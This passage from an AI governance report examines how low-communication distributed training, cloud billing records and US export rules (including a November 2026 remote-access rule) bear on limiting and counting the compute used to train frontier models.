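All of these tests compare a model with a declared one, so somebody has to decide how much a model may change before it counts as a different model. A hash is too strict for this, because compressing the weights changes the hash even though most customers would say they were still using the same model. Setting the tolerance in Karvonen and colleagues' test raises the same issue. They found that switching between two widely used software packages changed the results about as much as one of the compression settings they wanted to catch, and they leave it to the user to decide which differences are acceptable.

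Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour with little computation. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, so a snapshot of the original weights would be the same before and after. Even if a government has tested the original model for dangerous abilities, a matching hash of its weights does not show that the fine-tuned version is safe.

Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. Merging two models the size of the largest Llama 3 takes about 8 × 10^11 operations, which an H100 at peak speed can do in less than a thousandth of a second. The merged model has no training run of its own, so its owner needs the transcripts of both original models and a record of the merge to explain a snapshot of it.

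A distilled model has its own starting weights and transcript, so every test in this section would correctly identify it as a different model from the one it learned from. The tests cannot determine whether the restrictions on that earlier model should also apply to the distilled one.

Legislators or treaty parties have to settle these questions, because the answers depend on what a rule is for. A rule could treat a model as new after a set amount of further training, or after any change that raises its score on a test of dangerous abilities. Developers would then have to declare which earlier models each new model came from, and a verifier could check the declarations against the transcripts. Ansari found that regulators have no independent way to detect fine-tuning or distillation that developers use to get around compute thresholds.

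A rule about a model's abilities would depend less on how a new model is defined. Shavit points out that a verifier with a full transcript also has the weights, and could test them directly in the trusted cluster. But this works only for models the verifier finds. His scheme is meant for large runs, and he acknowledges that people can fine-tune an existing model on a few consumer GPUs, which nobody would inspect.

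## Experiments in training across weakly connected sites

Connection limits are useful only if a large training run needs fast links between all its chips. O'Gara and colleagues call high-bandwidth communication between accelerators a key requirement for training the most advanced systems. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that in ordinary training, the chips update each other several times a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, this way over home internet connections that upload about 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years.

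Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train models with far fewer exchanges, and several groups have used them over the ordinary internet.

### How sites train apart

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training) in 2023. Each site, which can be a data center or a single server, trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally compares notes with the others:

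1. All sites start from the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for a set number of updates.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference is the site's combined update for the round.
4. The sites exchange these updates and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the starting weights, along with some momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. The next round then begins.

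*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the momentum in step 5 gives much better models than plain averaging. Epoch AI reports that the 2023 experiments allowed up to 500 updates between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500.

Sites can also keep training during an exchange. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that gradients change sharply from one update to the next, so an old gradient is of little use, but weights change slowly enough that a site can use an average that is a few updates old.

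Other methods make each exchange smaller. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided each site's update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. They rounded each of these to 2 bits and used another 12 bits to record its position. A block then takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, which is 146 times smaller. Each site adds most of what it did not send to its next update, so that information can still be sent later.

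### A worked bandwidth example

These figures are calculated, not measured. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A link of 10 gigabits per second carries that in 112 seconds. If sites exchange weights every 30 minutes, sending one copy takes about 6 percent of each interval.

The share depends on how the sites average their updates. Ring averaging nearly doubles the share. In the Covenant run, each site instead downloaded the compressed updates of all the others.

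| What one site transfers every 30 minutes | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Share of the 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy, one way | 140 GB | 112 seconds | 6% |
| Ring averaging, uncompressed | up to 280 GB | 224 seconds | 12% |
| Compressed updates from 19 other sites | 36 GB | 29 seconds | 1.6% |

If the sites train during the transfer, they need not lose even this time. A limit of one gigabyte per second, as in the proposal that Ansari traces to the Commerce Department, is only slightly below the speed of the link in the example, so the full copy would take 140 seconds instead of 112. Applying this limit to the whole site would therefore hardly affect this kind of training.

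### Runs over the internet

In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 14 sites with eight H100s each. Each site trained alone for about 38 minutes at a time, and then the sites spent about eight minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were idle about 18 percent of the time. Epoch AI puts the training total at 6 × 10^22 operations, which works out to six operations per parameter per token. The same ratio can be used to estimate totals for runs whose developers did not publish them.

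Nous Research then trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, and described the run in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as the largest distributed one up to that time. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues published Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. In each round, its sites trained independently for 20 minutes and spent 70 seconds on the exchange, so the chips were working about 94.5 percent of the time.

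| Run | Parameters and tokens | Sites | Training operations | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion, 1 trillion | up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 | 57.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | several, over the internet | 2.9 × 10^23 (estimate) | 49.0% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | up to 20 | 4.8 × 10^23 (estimate) | 69.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion, 2 trillion | one cluster | 8.4 × 10^22 (estimate) | 61.3% |
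| K2 | 65 billion, 1.4 trillion | one cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 (estimate) | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion, 2 trillion | one cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 (estimate) | 71.3% |

The averages come from scores that Lidin and colleagues measured for all six models. Covenant-72B matched K2, a conventionally trained model that used slightly more computation. Consilience used more than three times as much computation as LLaMA-2-7B and did worse on every test. Training over the internet can therefore produce a good model, but a large amount of computation does not guarantee one.

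The comparison with K2 is weaker than it looks because the two models were trained on different data, and better data could hide a loss in model quality caused by slow links. Lidin and colleagues say that their comparisons are not fully controlled.

The bandwidth figures are also inconsistent. The reported download speed is at most 500 megabits per second. But a compressed update for 72 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at that speed would take about ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The links were probably faster than stated, perhaps because the limit applied to each of a site's eight GPUs. At 500 megabits per second for the whole site, the chips would have worked only about two-thirds of the time. Either speed is far below the draft treaty's threshold of 25 gigabits per second between machines.

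### Controlled comparisons

Google DeepMind has published the best evidence on quality at equal computation. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once as eight separate groups. The divided version scored 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for the ordinary one, and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 58.7. Results were similar for models of 2 and 9 billion parameters.

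Their method, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets a group of chips fall behind or drop out without stopping the others. When they combined two generations of Google's TPU chips, the slowest groups ran 18 percent behind the fastest, yet the model did about as well as one trained with all groups waiting for each other. The experiments used thousands of chips at most, with software simulating the failures expected in much larger clusters.

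*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a separate test over real distances, in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have been over the same kind of link. The paper gives no test scores for that model, so the evidence on quality comes from the other experiments.

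### Splitting the model between sites

In all of these runs, each site needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out that this excludes most volunteers, because each Covenant participant needed eight NVIDIA B200 chips, at about $50 an hour. Regulators could also use this requirement by keeping groups of connected chips too small to hold a frontier model, so that no group could train a copy alone.

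Pluralis Research has tested *Agora*, a system in which each machine holds only a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next machine over the internet. This normally takes far too much bandwidth. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that the machines send each other a hundred times less data.

From May to June 2026, Pluralis trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using 330 volunteer machines. No more than about 60 of them took part at a time. Each volunteer needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second, and most used gaming or workstation graphics cards. Avraham and colleagues report that the model's error stayed close to that of a conventional run, and that the system processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a group of H100s in a data center.

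The run took 3.1 × 10^22 operations over 40 days, about as many as 22 H100s would perform in that time at 4 × 10^14 operations per second each. Pluralis also ran the first and last parts of the model on its own machines. The experiment shows that small machines can share a small model over slow links, but Llama 3's largest version has nearly 50 times as many parameters as the one in this run.

According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, Macrocosmos split a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, across 48 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips in five American data centers and trained it at about 65 percent of the speed of a single cluster. Macrocosmos and TAO Daily both have a stake in the result, since Macrocosmos built the system and TAO Daily covers the cryptocurrency network it runs on. The speed also doesn't show how good the model is.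 At their peak of about 312 trillion operations per second each, 48 A100s would need about 17 months to train a model of that size on Covenant's 1.1 trillion tokens.

### Work that needs few exchanges

Some AI work needs little communication even without new methods. A developer can use an existing model to generate synthetic training data on many separate groups of chips, then collect the text at the end. A 10-gigabit-per-second link carries a billion tokens in about three seconds.

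Reinforcement learning is almost as easy to divide across sites. Generating the model's attempts at problems takes more chip time than learning from them. The chips generating attempts can also use a copy of the model that is two to five updates old, so they do not have to wait for new weights.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, using more than 800 machines. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating attempts supplied four times as much computation as the machines doing the training. The new weights have to reach every group, and they take up 64 gigabytes, which takes 51 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. The traffic in the other direction is tiny, because an attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes.

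A connection limit would therefore have little effect on this work as long as each group can hold the model. This matters more as developers shift computation away from initial training on text. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a plan for a future ten-gigawatt run, Epoch AI expects that much of the computation would in practice go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

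### How far training over the internet could scale

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which does not change that estimate much and is about 21 times below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

The runs are growing quickly. Epoch calculates that they have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier training. If both rates held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, and would pass the AI Act's threshold about a year after Covenant. Epoch doubts that the growth can continue that long, because volunteers would have to contribute far more hardware. It compares two existing networks:

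- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. In 100 days, that would add up to about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the AI Act's threshold.
- Bitcoin's miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for the frontier at the end of 2025.

From these comparisons, Epoch concludes that training runs over the internet could use 50 to 5,000 times more computation than they did in 2025, but will probably not reach the frontier this decade. It considers bandwidth the smaller obstacle. It estimates that stronger compression would let a run like INTELLECT-1 train a model eight times larger with 64 times the computation, and that continuing to train during exchanges would allow about four times more. Both changes would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10^25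 operations, though nobody has tested all the techniques together at that scale.

Epoch's limit on volunteers does not apply to a company that already owns its chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also distinguishes large companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that pool machines over the internet. For the developer in the earlier example, with 10,000 chips in separate groups, the question is how much the separation would slow training.

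### What separation costs a developer

Dividing a training run among more sites makes it less efficient. Epoch AI estimates from earlier experiments with DiLoCo that a run across eight sites needs 1.5 times as many operations as a run at one site to get the same result. If every further eight-fold increase in sites multiplied the operations by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as many as one site.

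The table applies that rule to the developer's 3.1 × 10^25 operations. It shows the size of the conventional run that would produce a model of the same quality.

| Chips in each group | Number of groups | Extra operations needed | Equivalent conventional run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 times | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 64 | 156 | 2.7 times | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 8 | 1,250 | 4.0 times | 7.7 × 10^24 |

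By this estimate, a developer limited to groups of 64 chips would lose more than half the value of its hardware, but its model would still match one trained conventionally with computation above the AI Act's threshold. The estimate is rough because it extends a pattern from eight sites to more than a thousand. It also leaves out memory, and a group of eight chips would not have enough to hold a copy of a large model. The penalty may be smaller for larger models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no penalty with eight groups, and they say their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. But the largest model in their comparisons had 9 billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger.

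All 3.1 × 10^25 operations contributed to the model, so they all count toward the legal total even though the sites were separate. The run therefore exceeds the threshold in every row of the table.

### Why large developers still prefer dense clusters

A company that can build a single large cluster has good reasons to do so. Epoch AI lists the drawbacks of dividing a run: more links that can fail, more complicated software, and separate permits and workers for each site. A divided cluster is also limited to training methods that need little communication, while one with fast links can run any method, including those not yet invented. Even Prime Intellect trained its later INTELLECT-3 model in one place.

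The main reason to divide a training run among several sites is the limited supply of electricity. American utilities take more than 55 months to process requests to connect sites of over 200 megawatts, and few places could supply ten gigawatts. Epoch therefore designed a ten-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical cable. It estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

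Unlike in DiLoCo, the sites in this design exchange full gradients after every update, about every five seconds, over links of 6 petabits per second. That is 750,000 times the limit of one gigabyte per second, so such a limit would stop this plan. Google has also run conventional training across nearby buildings for Gemini 2.5, and NVIDIA has tested it with a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart.

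Epoch expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to divide runs only when they have no other option. But that forecast is about companies that are free to build dense clusters. A connection limit would remove that option, and a developer would then weigh the drawbacks of dividing a run against not training the model at all.

### Runs with nobody trying to stop them

The organisers of these experiments did not have to hide anything, and no regulator tried to slow or block the exchanges. They did defend their runs against dishonest volunteers. The Covenant run scored each site's update by checking whether it improved the model on the data assigned to that site, and excluded sites that seemed to be copying others.

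Pluralis admitted volunteers through a central service called the Authorizer. It checked each machine's hardware, connection and software, then issued a signed credential that expired unless renewed. A second program recorded which machines were present at each point in the run. Although Pluralis described the run as open to anyone, it therefore had a list of the machines that took part, which a regulator lacks. Google's system goes further and keeps vector clocks, the kind of record that underlies Petrie and Aarne's travelling log, but its clocks count training steps instead of operations.

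A cooperative organiser could share such records with a regulator, but a developer trying to evade a limit could run the same software and delete them. The experiments do not show how well such a developer could disguise the exchanges, or how much a regulator could slow the run by interfering with those exchanges.

### Which limits this weakens

Low-communication training weakens limits on which chips may connect. In the fixed set, a DiLoCo update can travel over each group's slow outside link as ordinary data. Sites in the Covenant run exchanged updates through a commercial storage service, without connecting to each other directly. In Google's system, ordinary processors rather than AI chips average the updates. In both of these systems, chips that check each other's identities before connecting would have no direct connection between sites to check.

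A site in the Covenant run downloads only about 36 gigabytes per round. Spread over 20 minutes, that is about 240 megabits per second, one thirty-third of the limit of one gigabyte per second. A regulator could lower the limit, but setting it below 240 megabits per second would also hinder ordinary work, such as loading a new model onto the chips.

The delay of a few seconds that Petrie and Aarne suggest for outside data does not help much either. With 20-minute rounds, a three-second delay adds 0.25 percent to the training time. Their suggested three-month delay would still prevent the exchanges, as would auditing the incoming data if the auditors recognised the updates.

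Licensing still works when a training run is split across sites, because each chip needs a licence for its work wherever the other chips are. Splitting a run even increases the number of licences a developer needs, since it takes more operations to reach the same quality. Location checks also still work for each chip, but the sites can be much smaller. Each Covenant site needed only eight chips, which draw far less than the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find a data center, so a regulator would depend more on sales records and registries to know which chips exist.

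Both measures also depend on which chips the rules cover. CNAS's proposed security module, for instance, is meant for high-performance data-center chips, but more than half of the volunteer machines in the Pluralis run used NVIDIA gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and 5090.

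## How cloud operators and regulators add up compute today

Pluralis could list the machines in its training run because volunteers had to register before they joined. A cloud operator, which rents out computers in its own data centers, has a similar list for every customer because it has to bill them. Operators and regulators already use accounts, contracts and declarations to add up compute across many chips, and very little of this depends on proofs from the chips themselves.

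### What an operator's records show

A bill for rented accelerators lists the account, the type and number of chips, and the rental period. From these, the operator can calculate an upper bound on the customer's computation without looking at the customer's data. For example, a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days pays for 2.16 million chip-hours. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could perform at most 7.7 × 10^24 operations in that time. At the speed in the earlier examples, they would perform about 3.1 × 10^24.

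Other records narrow down what the chips were doing.

| Record | What an operator can learn from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Which account paid for how many chips, and for how long | Who is behind the account |
| Scheduling | Which machines worked on the same job, and when | Jobs inside a block of machines that the customer manages |
| Power | How hard the machines worked, and whether they sped up and slowed down together | Which model they were working on |
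| Network traffic | Which machines exchanged data, and how much | What the data contained, if the customer encrypted it |

When customers submit jobs to the operator's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, its log lists the machines used for each job. Meter readings don't include this information. But large customers often rent whole blocks of servers for months and run their own scheduler on them. The operator's log then contains a single reservation of, say, 1,000 chips, whether the customer trains one model on them or ten.

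Power data can help separate those cases, because the chips in a training run work largely in step. Meta reported that when tens of thousands of chips pause together, for example to save a checkpoint, the power demand of the whole data center can change by tens of megawatts. Ten unrelated jobs would pause at different times, so their swings would partly cancel out. Network records help too, because the operator runs all the switches and can combine their records into a map of the cluster.

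Colocation providers have much less information than this. They supply the building, power and cooling for servers that belong to their tenants. They can read their own electricity meters, but the tenants run the machines and may rent them out to customers of their own. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025), these providers may have assumed in the past that US export controls did not concern them. The law firm advises them to find out which chips they house, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose, because the controls apply to a chip for as long as it exists.

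### Telling training from other work

Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies can tell how much computation a job used, and whether it was training a model or running one, from data they mostly have already and without reading anything confidential. They cited a test on published monitoring logs of processor, memory and storage use from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. Software trained on those logs classified jobs with 95 percent accuracy.

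That figure is an old result from a university machine, and its usefulness to a regulator depends on how rare the jobs of interest are. Suppose a cloud runs 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are large training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would find 19 of the 20 training runs but also flag about 500 ordinary jobs. An operator could reduce the false alarms by checking only jobs that use more than 1,000 chips. If 200 jobs are that large, including all 20 training runs, the software would flag the same 19 and only nine ordinary jobs.

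The university's researchers also had no reason to disguise their work. A customer hiding a training run could mix in other jobs, insert pauses, or use a low-communication training method, which changes the traffic between machines. The 95 percent figure doesn't measure how well the software would perform against such a customer. Kimpson's newer experiment with electric current included disguised training, but only on a single GPU, and the same researcher designed both the disguises and the test.

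### One customer, several providers

Even a perfect classifier would cover only the machines of the operator that runs it. Suppose a customer rents 1,500 H100s from each of five providers for 90 days. Each provider could correctly calculate that its chips performed about 4.7 × 10^24 operations, less than half the AI Act's threshold. Together, the five sets of chips performed 2.3 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold. If the customer used them all to train one model, no provider's records would show that the training run had crossed the threshold, even if those records were accurate and complete.

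Large companies spread their business across several cloud providers for ordinary commercial reasons. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of US export rules, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other clouds.

To get the customer's total, somebody has to collect the five bills and recognise that the same customer paid them. The accounts may be in the names of different subsidiaries, or of a reseller that rents chips from a cloud and rents them out again, in which case the same chip-hours appear on two bills. Names, ownership records and contracts can settle these questions, so regulations that try to cover rented chips concentrate on knowing who the customer is.

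### From link speed to totals in US export rules

US export controls on AI chips at first tried to limit clusters through a property of each chip. The rule of October 2022 covered chips that were fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded by selling the H800 in China, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed on 16-bit numbers but with NVLink bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

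The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the test a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced link speed with performance density, which relates a chip's total processing performance to its size. The new test covered the H800, but it still applied to one chip at a time and no longer accounted for how well chips work together.

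The next step was to limit how many chips a buyer or country could collect. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, set these limits in total TPP, the sum of the chips' ratings. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, a buyer in a middle group of countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and each of those countries had an allocation of 790 million TPP for its installed chips. At about 15,800 TPP per H100, that comes to 1,700 chips a year per buyer and 50,000 per country. No chip could have checked either limit, because both depended on who owned the other chips. Exporters and BIS would have tracked the totals using sales records and licences. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

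A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) uses a more unusual total, the seller's shipments of a product. It allows certain chips to go to China on the condition that shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of those to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient must also screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. Under the shipment limit, one chip could be legal to export and an identical chip in an identical server illegal, depending on how many others NVIDIA had shipped to US customers.

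### Thresholds for reporting a cluster or a training run

Other rules require companies to report the clusters they have built, without restricting the chip trade. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a reportable cluster as machines in a single data center, "transitively" connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. Because of the word "transitively", a chain of machines counted as one cluster even if each was connected only to its neighbours, so the definition covered clusters that a cap on each chip's partners could allow.

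The definition had other gaps. It did not specify a number format, so a cluster of 60,000 H100s could be well below the limit, at about 6 × 10^19 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or above it, at 1.2 × 10^20 on 8-bit numbers. Two sites of 100,000 chips each counted as separate clusters even if a fast cable joined them. 60,000 chips, each running at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 48 days. The order covered such runs separately by requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with potentially dangerous abilities. Commerce proposed a rule in early 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

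The EU AI Act's threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute, which according to the Act's preamble includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that explain how to calculate the number. A developer can count the operations its model's design requires, or it can multiply four quantities: the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed, and the average share of that speed they achieved. For the developer with 10,000 chips in the earlier example, the second method gives the same 3.1 × 10^25 operations as the meters on the chips. The developer can assign these operations to a model because it already knows which chips worked on which model. The Commission accepts estimates that are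 accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer whose honest estimate is 8 × 10^24 may have passed the threshold.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another's model also becomes responsible for the result if, as a rough test, it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Smaller modifications make the model more capable but are not counted in anyone's reported total. The threshold of 10^26 operations in California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, does include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes that a developer makes to an earlier model.

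EU and California law both make the developer responsible for estimating a model's compute. Neither law requires cloud operators to report the chip-hours behind a customer's model, although their bills would be the obvious check on the developer's estimate.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, US export rules did not clearly cover rented computing. BIS wrote in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export (The Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them, and data centers in neighbouring countries grew to meet the demand. The National Law Review (2026) lists Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the places that suddenly became leading importers of American AI chips.

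In mid-November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that took effect on 19 November. Its purpose is to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from certain countries. It covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or one of 19 other countries under a US arms embargo.

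WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes aggregate TPP as the sum for all the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group. Because TPP already adjusts for number format, the 12 million TPP threshold avoids the ambiguity in the executive order. At 16 bits, it equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second for any type of chip.

The group can span several sites. The rule applies the threshold to one data center or to "linked data centers", defined as facilities whose network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole" (quoted in The Legal 500). According to The National Law Review, the definition includes "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". An operator therefore cannot get under the threshold by moving half of a customer's chips to another linked building. Morrison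 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would add them together, and to consider keeping the chips that serve covered customers separate from their other chips.

The rule limits a cluster's capacity by counting the chips available to a class of customers, whether the chips train a model, answer questions or sit unused. Two provisions, however, depend on how the chips are used. Computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, does not need a licence if the supplier files a report, but somebody then has to know that the customer does nothing else with the chips. The rule also covers customers from other countries who train models for a covered company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An operator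 can look up a customer's headquarters in a company register, but no register records whom the customer trains models for.

### Who has to know, and who has to ask

The supplier's duty depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it lacks such knowledge, a supplier of chips or servers has to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them. If the data center refuses to answer or cannot, the supplier is presumed to have known, unless it clears up the doubt before shipping.

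The duty continues after the sale. An operator that later starts renting too much capacity to covered companies has made a "transfer" under the rule, even if the chips have not moved, and needs its own licence. Sellers have to warn their buyers of this, according to a second article in The National Law Review (2026). Operators that were already providing such services on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the result as layered "know your customer" requirements.

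BIS also says that an older rule, from October 2023, has applied to rented computing all along. That rule restricts exports "for an entity" from a covered country, which BIS reads as including a customer that uses more than half of a data center's computing power. The two tests cover different arrangements. A Chinese company renting 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data center uses 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold but more than half of the site's computing power. If it rents 40,000 of the 100,000 chips in a large data center, it uses more than 50 times the new threshold but only 40% of the chips.

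Lawyers doubt that all of this will hold up. WilmerHale points out that BIS supported a bill to give the agency authority over cloud computing, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past rentals contestable. The rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

The rule also leaves out data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. According to the National Law Review, a Chinese company renting chips in an American facility falls outside the rule's terms.

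The rule requires a licence, regardless of who will use the chips, for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points for smuggling. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the product, its TPP, the quantity, the companies involved and their ultimate parents. BIS could use these reports to add up one company's purchases from several suppliers, which a single supplier cannot do. The reports cover only new sales to part of the market, so they would not include chips already installed.

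### 757 chips for a year

An H100 is rated at 15,832 TPP, so 757 of them total 11.98 million TPP, just under the 12 million threshold, and one more exceeds it. With the newer B200, at most 333 chips stay under the threshold. Four of NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, each with 72 B200s, total 10.4 million TPP, and a fifth rack exceeds the threshold.

These installations are small. The 757 H100s would draw about half a megawatt themselves and roughly one megawatt with their servers. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, which is also about the size at which satellites reliably find them.

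However, the threshold limits speed, and a customer can keep the chips for as long as it likes. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 757 H100s reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in 382 days. DeepSeek's V3 run used 2,048 chips for 56 days. At the same efficiency, 757 chips could complete that run in about five months.

The wording the law firms quote also sets no minimum rental period, so a short rental can need a licence when a long one does not. The table shows four arrangements with covered customers, again at 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip.

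| Arrangement | TPP that counts | Over 12 million? | Operations performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company rents 758 H100s for an hour | 12.0 million | Yes | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| One company rents 757 H100s for a year | 11.98 million | No | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Ten unrelated companies each rent 80 H100s for a year in one data center | 12.7 million | Yes | 1.0 × 10^24 for each company |
| One company rents 750 H100s for a year in each of ten unlinked data centers | 11.9 million in each | No | 9.5 × 10^25 in total |

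The one-hour rental provides less than a thousandth of the computation of the year-long one. In the third row, the rule adds up the access of ten customers who may be unrelated, because it counts the access of all covered companies at a site. The older test of more than half a data center's computing could still cover some of the arrangements marked "No", depending on the size of the site.

The last row matters most for large models. In a year, the ten groups together perform almost ten times as much computation as the AI Act's threshold, and low-communication training could let the customer use them for a single model. It is unclear whether that makes the data centers "linked". The definition covers digital links and does not obviously require the operators to set them up, so BIS could argue that a customer who trains one model across ten sites has joined them into a unified whole. But each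 of the ten competing operators would have to know about the other nine before it could add up all the chips. Morrison Foerster names the BIS threshold and the way it adds up sites as key issues for comments to BIS.

A lower threshold would not fix this by itself. With a threshold of 1.2 million TPP, or 75 H100s, the customer in the last row would need 100 providers instead of ten, which is harder to arrange but still possible. To cover total compute, the rule would have to multiply each customer's chips by the time it used them and add the results across providers. Every operator has its customers' chip use and time in its billing records, but the rule does not set up a register where BIS could add up the totals from different providers.

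### A location report from every chip

Congress is working on a requirement that applies to individual chips. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, chip makers would also have to report credible information that their products had reached forbidden users.

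The bill does not require one particular method of checking a chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated location checks on H100s using timed signals. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the bill would also accept inspections and sworn statements, though signals are the hardest of the three to evade.

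In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, NVIDIA's trade association, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could meet them, though never in writing. NVIDIA did not confirm his account. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, NVIDIA has since announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology.

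The bill is close to becoming law but has not yet passed. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included it. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cited unnamed people who said congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to keep it in the final package. Both chambers still have to pass that package, but they have passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

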